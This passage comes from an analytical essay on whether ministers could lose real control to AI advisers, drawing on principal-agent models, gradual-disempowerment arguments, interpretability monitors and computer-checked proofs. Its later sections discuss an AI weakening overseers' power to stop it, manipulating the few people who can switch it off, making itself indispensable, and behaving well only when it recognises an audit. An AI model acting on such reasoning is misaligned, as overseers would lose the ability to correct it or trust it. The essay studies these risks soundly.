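This could give a minister a better view of her AI advisers' thinking than Kennedy had of his generals'. It might show, for example, that an adviser expected an option to fail even though its briefing recommended it. But the training rewards descriptions from which the adviser's internal activity can be accurately rebuilt, and doesn't directly reward true ones, so a description can read well and still be wrong.

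Anthropic's interpretability researchers have moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards tools that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). They did so partly because they worry that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

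So the claim that AI advisers are easier to inspect than civil servants is partly true now, and could become more or less true depending on whether these tools improve faster than written reasoning deteriorates. It also depends on who is inspecting, because, as Slavkovik and colleagues point out, the producer can examine and change a system's internal workings, while the user sees only its behaviour. A ministry that rents its adviser would have to ask the company whether the adviser was honest, much as the FAA relied on Boeing to describe MCAS. It could avoid this by running an open model, whose internals anyone can examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions of their tool for several such models, but the ministry would need staff who knew how to use it.

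## Which conditions carry over from human to AI advisers

The case for thinking that a minister would lose control to AI advisers is a short argument:

1. Advisers gain real authority when checking them is costly, the principal has few alternatives, rejecting the advice is painful and the adviser's aims differ from hers.
2. AI advisers will meet these conditions more fully than human advisers do.
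3. So people who keep the formal right to overrule AI advisers will be sovereign in name only.

### The human cases compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Who decided, and on whose work | Cost of checking | Other sources or proposals | What refusing would mean | Difference in aims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon voters, school officials | Low | None on the ballot | Closed schools in many districts, before 1987 | Officials wanted bigger budgets | Bigger budgets where schools might close |
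| British ministers, civil servants | High, for lack of time | Special advisers, outside reviews | Delay | Usually small | Officials settle many details, often by guessing the minister's wishes |
| Kennedy, his generals | Very high for the strike estimate | Civilian experts, the blockade plan | Choosing the blockade | The chiefs wanted a large attack | He gave up the small strike and refused the large one |
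| Congress, federal agencies | Moderate | Courts, committees, interest groups | Passing a new law | Varied | Disputed |
| The FAA, Boeing | Very high | Almost none | A delayed plane | Partly shared aims | The FAA approved software it didn't understand |
| Ming emperors, grand secretaries | Moderate | Eunuchs, secret reports | Writing the reply himself | Sharp over the heir, otherwise varied | Depended on the emperor |
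| State legislators, writers of model bills | High for those with little staff | Few | Almost no cost | Usually small | Some sponsored bills they hadn't read |
| Sadat and Begin, American drafters | Low, with expert lawyers | Their own drafts | A failed summit | Large | The Americans kept the structure and lost many clauses |
| Johnson, the military command | High | The CIA, George Ball | A public row over the numbers | The command wanted a low count | He probably knew the count was doubtful |

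An adviser can gain power without all four conditions. Oregon's voters could judge a budget well enough, but officials could still ask for more money when the alternative was closed schools. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but it didn't know it had a reason to. A good alternative can also help a principal who is otherwise in a weak position, as the blockade did for Kennedy.

Differing aims are a somewhat different kind of condition from the others on the list. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a minister checks less when her adviser's aims are close to hers, so a like-minded adviser decides more often. A difference in aims mainly determines how much she loses when he decides. The first step of the argument therefore treats two claims as one, that advisers take over decisions and that the people they advise are worse off as a result.

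### How AI advisers compare today

AI advisers clearly meet some of the conditions. They can write faster than anyone can read, and they increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. Models from rival companies offer a second opinion, but they make many of the same errors. The National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* adds that when a system ranks a commander's options, its framing begins to shape what he sees before he deliberates.

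But officials who dislike a chatbot's answer can still easily ignore it, because the ministry can do the work without it. Nobody knows how far AI systems' aims will differ from those of the people they advise, and the difference could be smaller than it is with many human officials. The second step is therefore a forecast, and it is weakest on how hard it will be to refuse AI advice.

The third step, in which a minister is sovereign in name only, can be defined by whether the result would change if she wanted something else. If a new minister arrives with opposite aims and the recommendations stay the same, she has little power beyond her title. A minister who signs every recommendation may still hold power, since her adviser may have worked out what she wants.

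### Keeping the vote and losing the influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. A government needs its citizens' taxes, and it needs police and soldiers, who could refuse orders. This gives citizens influence even between elections. If AI systems take over people's work, that influence shrinks, and votes may not be enough to replace it.

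They draw a comparison with states that live on oil revenue. Such a government depends less on taxpayers, so it has less reason to listen to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for its administration and security could be in much the same position. It might be efficient and fairly pleasant to live under. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant. People might need more AI to review all this.

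No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would be enough, because a state or company that kept people in charge would fall behind one that didn't. They also think the problem would remain even if each system did what its designers intended. Their evidence is mainly historical parallels. The oil states show only that governments can neglect citizens they don't need, not that governments would lose control of their advisers.

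In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make such a loss measurable using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A group is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing among themselves. A decisive group is minimal if removing any one member would stop it being decisive.

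In a committee of five that decides by majority, the smallest group that can carry a vote has three members, and there are ten such groups. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten groups is all human. If they take a third seat, none of the groups is all human, and the AI systems can outvote the two people. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the number, size and membership of these minimal groups.

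One account describes three ways people can lose power over decisions. Organisations can remove people from decisions or give AI systems a say in them, and AI systems can control the agenda. For example, suppose all five members of a committee are human, but an AI system picks two options out of ten for them to vote on. Even if all five agree, they can't choose an option that the AI system left out, so anyone measuring their power has to count the shortlisting as part of the decision.

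In the model, the process ends with a single minimal group that is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also fit that description, so it matters who is in the group as well as how many groups there are. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and regular checks on whether an organisation could go back to deciding without AI.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking warning signs such as how often people override a recommendation and how much time they have to decide. But the override rate, like a count of the submissions that British ministers reject, can fall either because the advice has improved or because people have stopped thinking about it.

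*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes two objections to the whole approach. The first is that a slow loss of influence gives people time to notice and respond, perhaps with the help of AI. This assumes that they would still be able to respond once they noticed. The second is that refusing to hand decisions to AI systems that really share human aims could itself be a grave mistake. This is consistent with Aghion and Tirole's argument that a minister does better by leaving most decisions to an excellent official.

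### A servant with no career to protect

Other people expect AI to strengthen the principal. Dame Evelyn Sharp fought to keep planning in her own ministry, and Niskanen's officials wanted bigger budgets, but an AI adviser has no department to defend or promotion to win. Kulveit and colleagues concede part of this, writing that AI systems, if people succeed in controlling them, don't build independent power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of personal conviction.

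Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that AI could also make government more transparent. Weber admired bureaucracy for its rules and files, which let people trace a decision to whoever was responsible. Schmitz and Bryson think well-designed AI can continue this, since software can record every step. They accept that responsibility sometimes disappears between an official and a machine, which they call an "ethics sink", but they blame this on how people design the system and the office around it.

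They set three conditions. Identifiable people must remain accountable for decisions. Officials must be able to verify that the systems they use work correctly. And governments should bring in AI only where it doesn't harm a bureaucracy's legitimacy or its ability to keep the state running well over the long term. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because if officials could always verify these systems easily, AI advisers would gain much less power over them.

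Schmitz and Bryson also see a drawback in replacing officials whose moral outlooks differ. Such officials correct one another, question instructions and sometimes expose wrongdoing. An obedient AI workforce would give a minister more control over her department, but citizens could be less protected because fewer people inside it might refuse an order.

### Whoever writes the instructions

An AI adviser's behavior depends largely on the people who trained it and wrote its instructions, so in one sense its power belongs to them. For example, a contractor might set up an assistant for every department and instruct it to leave out any option that needs a new law, perhaps only to save time. Ministers would then see no such options unless they asked for them, and they might never learn about the instruction.

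*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues that office politics continue when organisations use AI agents, but leverage moves to whoever controls an agent's objective and permissions. Shariff starts from Weber's distinction between the right to give an order and the likelihood that anyone will obey it, and proposes measuring the gap between an organisation's official chart of authority and how authority works in practice. The method includes an audit of who can change an agent's design. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real organisation.

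This gets worse when a few companies and models dominate. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that a handful of choices may then replace decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but they can't remove a company's model. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating choices about how to build AI as collective decisions, and using social choice theory to judge the procedures for making them. Under that proposal, somebody in the contractor's case would at least have to notice that leaving out new laws was a choice.

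The experiments on biased chatbots support this view, since hidden instructions were enough to shift people's choices. But builders don't always get the behaviour they want. Anthropic, for example, presumably didn't want its agents to submit a sensitive form on a real website. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further, arguing that some AI systems already act as centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and companies. They are describing the systems' effects, not claiming that AI is conscious or a person.

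Like ministers, the builders of an AI adviser are principals, and they have real authority over it only as long as they can tell what it is doing and change it. If they lose that ability, they will have power over ministers in name only, just as the ministers have only nominal power themselves.

### Is checking always costly?

In mathematics, people can now confirm results that they couldn't have found. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. It held that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. The refutation gives a method whose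 exponent is roughly n log log n / √(log n), which for large enough n is less than cn, however small c is.

The result came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow wrote that he hadn't verified the proof himself but that the hypothesis was "toast". Simpler proofs by other researchers had already appeared. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explained about an earlier result, anyone can run the check on a Lean proof, so nobody has to trust the company about the mathematics.

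A person still has to read the statements the computer has proved, but that can be a small job. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, describes a release where a checker could read 12 statements instead of 249 pages. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read the Lean statement of the new 3-SAT result and found it correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's.

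Szeider also worked out a limit the paper hadn't mentioned. The new method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the result is true and important to theorists but won't solve any real puzzle faster. The computer could check the proof, but an expert had to ask whether the method was useful. A minister who heard only that AI had found a faster method might have ordered new software.

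Software can check only parts of policy advice. In a paper on drinking water, it can check that the costings add up and that the quotations match their sources. It can't prove how many people will fall ill at a given contaminant limit, whether preventing those illnesses is worth £40 million, or that nobody left out a better option. If software could check four fifths of the paper's claims, an adviser who wanted to slant the paper would do so in the remaining fifth. The minister would still gain, because she could spend all of the twenty minutes she has for the paper on that fifth.

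Even in mathematics, it has been hard to write arguments in a form that a computer can check. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step so obvious that he had left it out of an earlier account of a proof, but very complicated to write in Lean. This work may be getting easier, since OpenAI had released a Lean proof of one of his examples of the difficulty by the time he published the post. It will get easier to a much smaller degree for arguments that use words like "safe" and "affordable", because people would first have to define those words.

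Someone can also check every step of an argument without understanding it. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes how Fortnow, as a new graduate student in 1985, spent many hours checking every step of a proof. When his supervisor asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. A minister in that position could rely on the advice but wouldn't know when a change in circumstances had made it wrong.

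Aghion and Tirole's model shows how much an adviser's power depends on how hard it is to check the advice. The table uses the earlier example of the minister whose best project is worth 100 to her and whose adviser's choice gives her 60 on average. She chooses how much to study, and the effort of learning originally reduced her payoff by 50E².

| Adviser | Cost of learning | She is informed | The adviser decides |
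|---|---|---|---|
| Human official, informed 80% of the time | As before | 52% | 38% |
| AI, informed 99% of the time | As before | 41% | 59% |
| AI, informed 99% of the time | Half | 81% | 19% |
| AI, informed 99% of the time | Four times | 10% | 89% |

A better adviser takes over more decisions if nothing else changes. But if AI also halves the effort of learning for the decision-maker, she makes more decisions herself than she did with the human official. The numbers are invented, and the effort could easily fall for some parts of her work and rise for others.

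The volume of advice may matter as much as its difficulty. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one night, some with Lean proofs and some without. Readers could quickly accept the results that a computer had checked, but the others had to wait for people to check them. People would also have to check most policy papers.

### Does power need a motive?

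Romer and Rosenthal's model depends on school officials wanting bigger budgets. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that almost any goal would give a capable AI system a reason to weaken people's power to stop it. If reaching the goal is worth 100 to the system and there is a 5% chance that people will step in and leave it with nothing, the system can expect 95 on average. Cutting that chance to 1% raises the average to 99, whatever the goal is.

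Giving the system a goal of human welfare doesn't remove this reason. That goal would keep it from harming people in general, but only a few people can stop the system. If twenty ministers oversee a system that serves 60 million people, manipulating those twenty would barely set back its goal. It could also make itself too useful to switch off, which needn't harm anyone.

Clark's argument applies only to a system that treats its goal as settled and places no value on correction. A system that is unsure whether it has understood its goal has good reason to let people intervene. Clark accepts that it is disputed whether real systems treat their goals as settled.

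Power can also shift without any such reasoning. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that skip human deliberation because they see it as slow and expensive. Each time they do, their staff get less practice, until nobody can challenge the system. In Sahoo's simulation, this becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards. Those figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, and no real institution has gone through the process.

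Selection could have a similar effect on the advisers. A government might try twenty AI advisers every year and keep the ten whose recommendations its officials accept most often. If some are more persuasive than others, the government will end up with persuasive ones, even if none of the twenty wants influence. The ones it keeps may or may not also be the most accurate.

An adviser can gain power without a motive, but a motive makes that power harder to take back. If an audit finds an accidental slant in an AI system's advice, people can correct it without the system resisting. But a system with a reason to keep its influence might behave well whenever it recognised an audit, so the audit could miss the problem.

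### Dismissing the adviser

A minister always has the formal power to stop using an AI adviser, but Boudreaux gives several reasons why a society might be unable to stop. If AI systems were already in control, they would have to agree to give up that control. People might also have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI systems from thousands of procedures would be slow and expensive.

A ministry could lose its skills without anyone deciding that it should. If it has 200 analysts, loses a tenth of them every year and doesn't replace them, it has about 96 after seven years, and some of them may never have written a paper without AI. The minister still has the right to dismiss the AI adviser, but the alternative is now much worse.

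In the Oregon example, a voter who wanted a budget of 100 would accept up to 110 when the reversion, the budget that applied if voters rejected the proposal, was 90, and up to 160 when it was 40. If the work of the minister's own analysts got that much worse, an adviser that favoured higher spending and knew the most she would accept could move her just as far from the budget she wanted.

Replacing one AI adviser with another is much easier than doing without them altogether. Similarly, Chinese emperors could dismiss any official but couldn't govern without officials. Competition between AI companies therefore limits any one company's power over a minister, but doesn't make her less dependent on AI.

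That makes it worth testing whether a ministry can work without AI before it has to. It could switch off its AI advisers for two weeks each year and record which decisions it could still make, how long they took and how good they were. Caps on reliance, like those in Oberman's model, would help staff keep the skills they need to work without AI.

### Observations that would help decide

Researchers could test whether people have lost influence by comparing agencies that rely heavily on AI advice with similar ones that don't, before and after an election changes the government. If policy followed the new government's wishes less closely in the agencies that relied on AI, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If it followed them at least as closely, that would count against the argument, even if ministers hardly ever overrode a recommendation. Failed switch-off exercises would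 be a warning that people's influence might not last.

Researchers could test Schmitz and Bryson's view that AI makes a better servant than a human official. They could add errors to papers written by each, remove options from them, and count how many of these changes the minister's staff caught. The view would gain support if staff caught more in the AI papers because of records and automatic checks. It would lose support if staff found the arithmetic mistakes but didn't notice the missing options.

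A government could test how much power the people who configure AI advisers have by letting an independent team change an adviser's instructions in a controlled trial. If Shariff is right, the recommendations will move the way the team intended, and ministers' decisions will follow. If the team couldn't reliably produce the shift it wanted, or if models from different companies kept giving the same advice whatever their instructions, the people who configure them would have less power than Shariff suggests.
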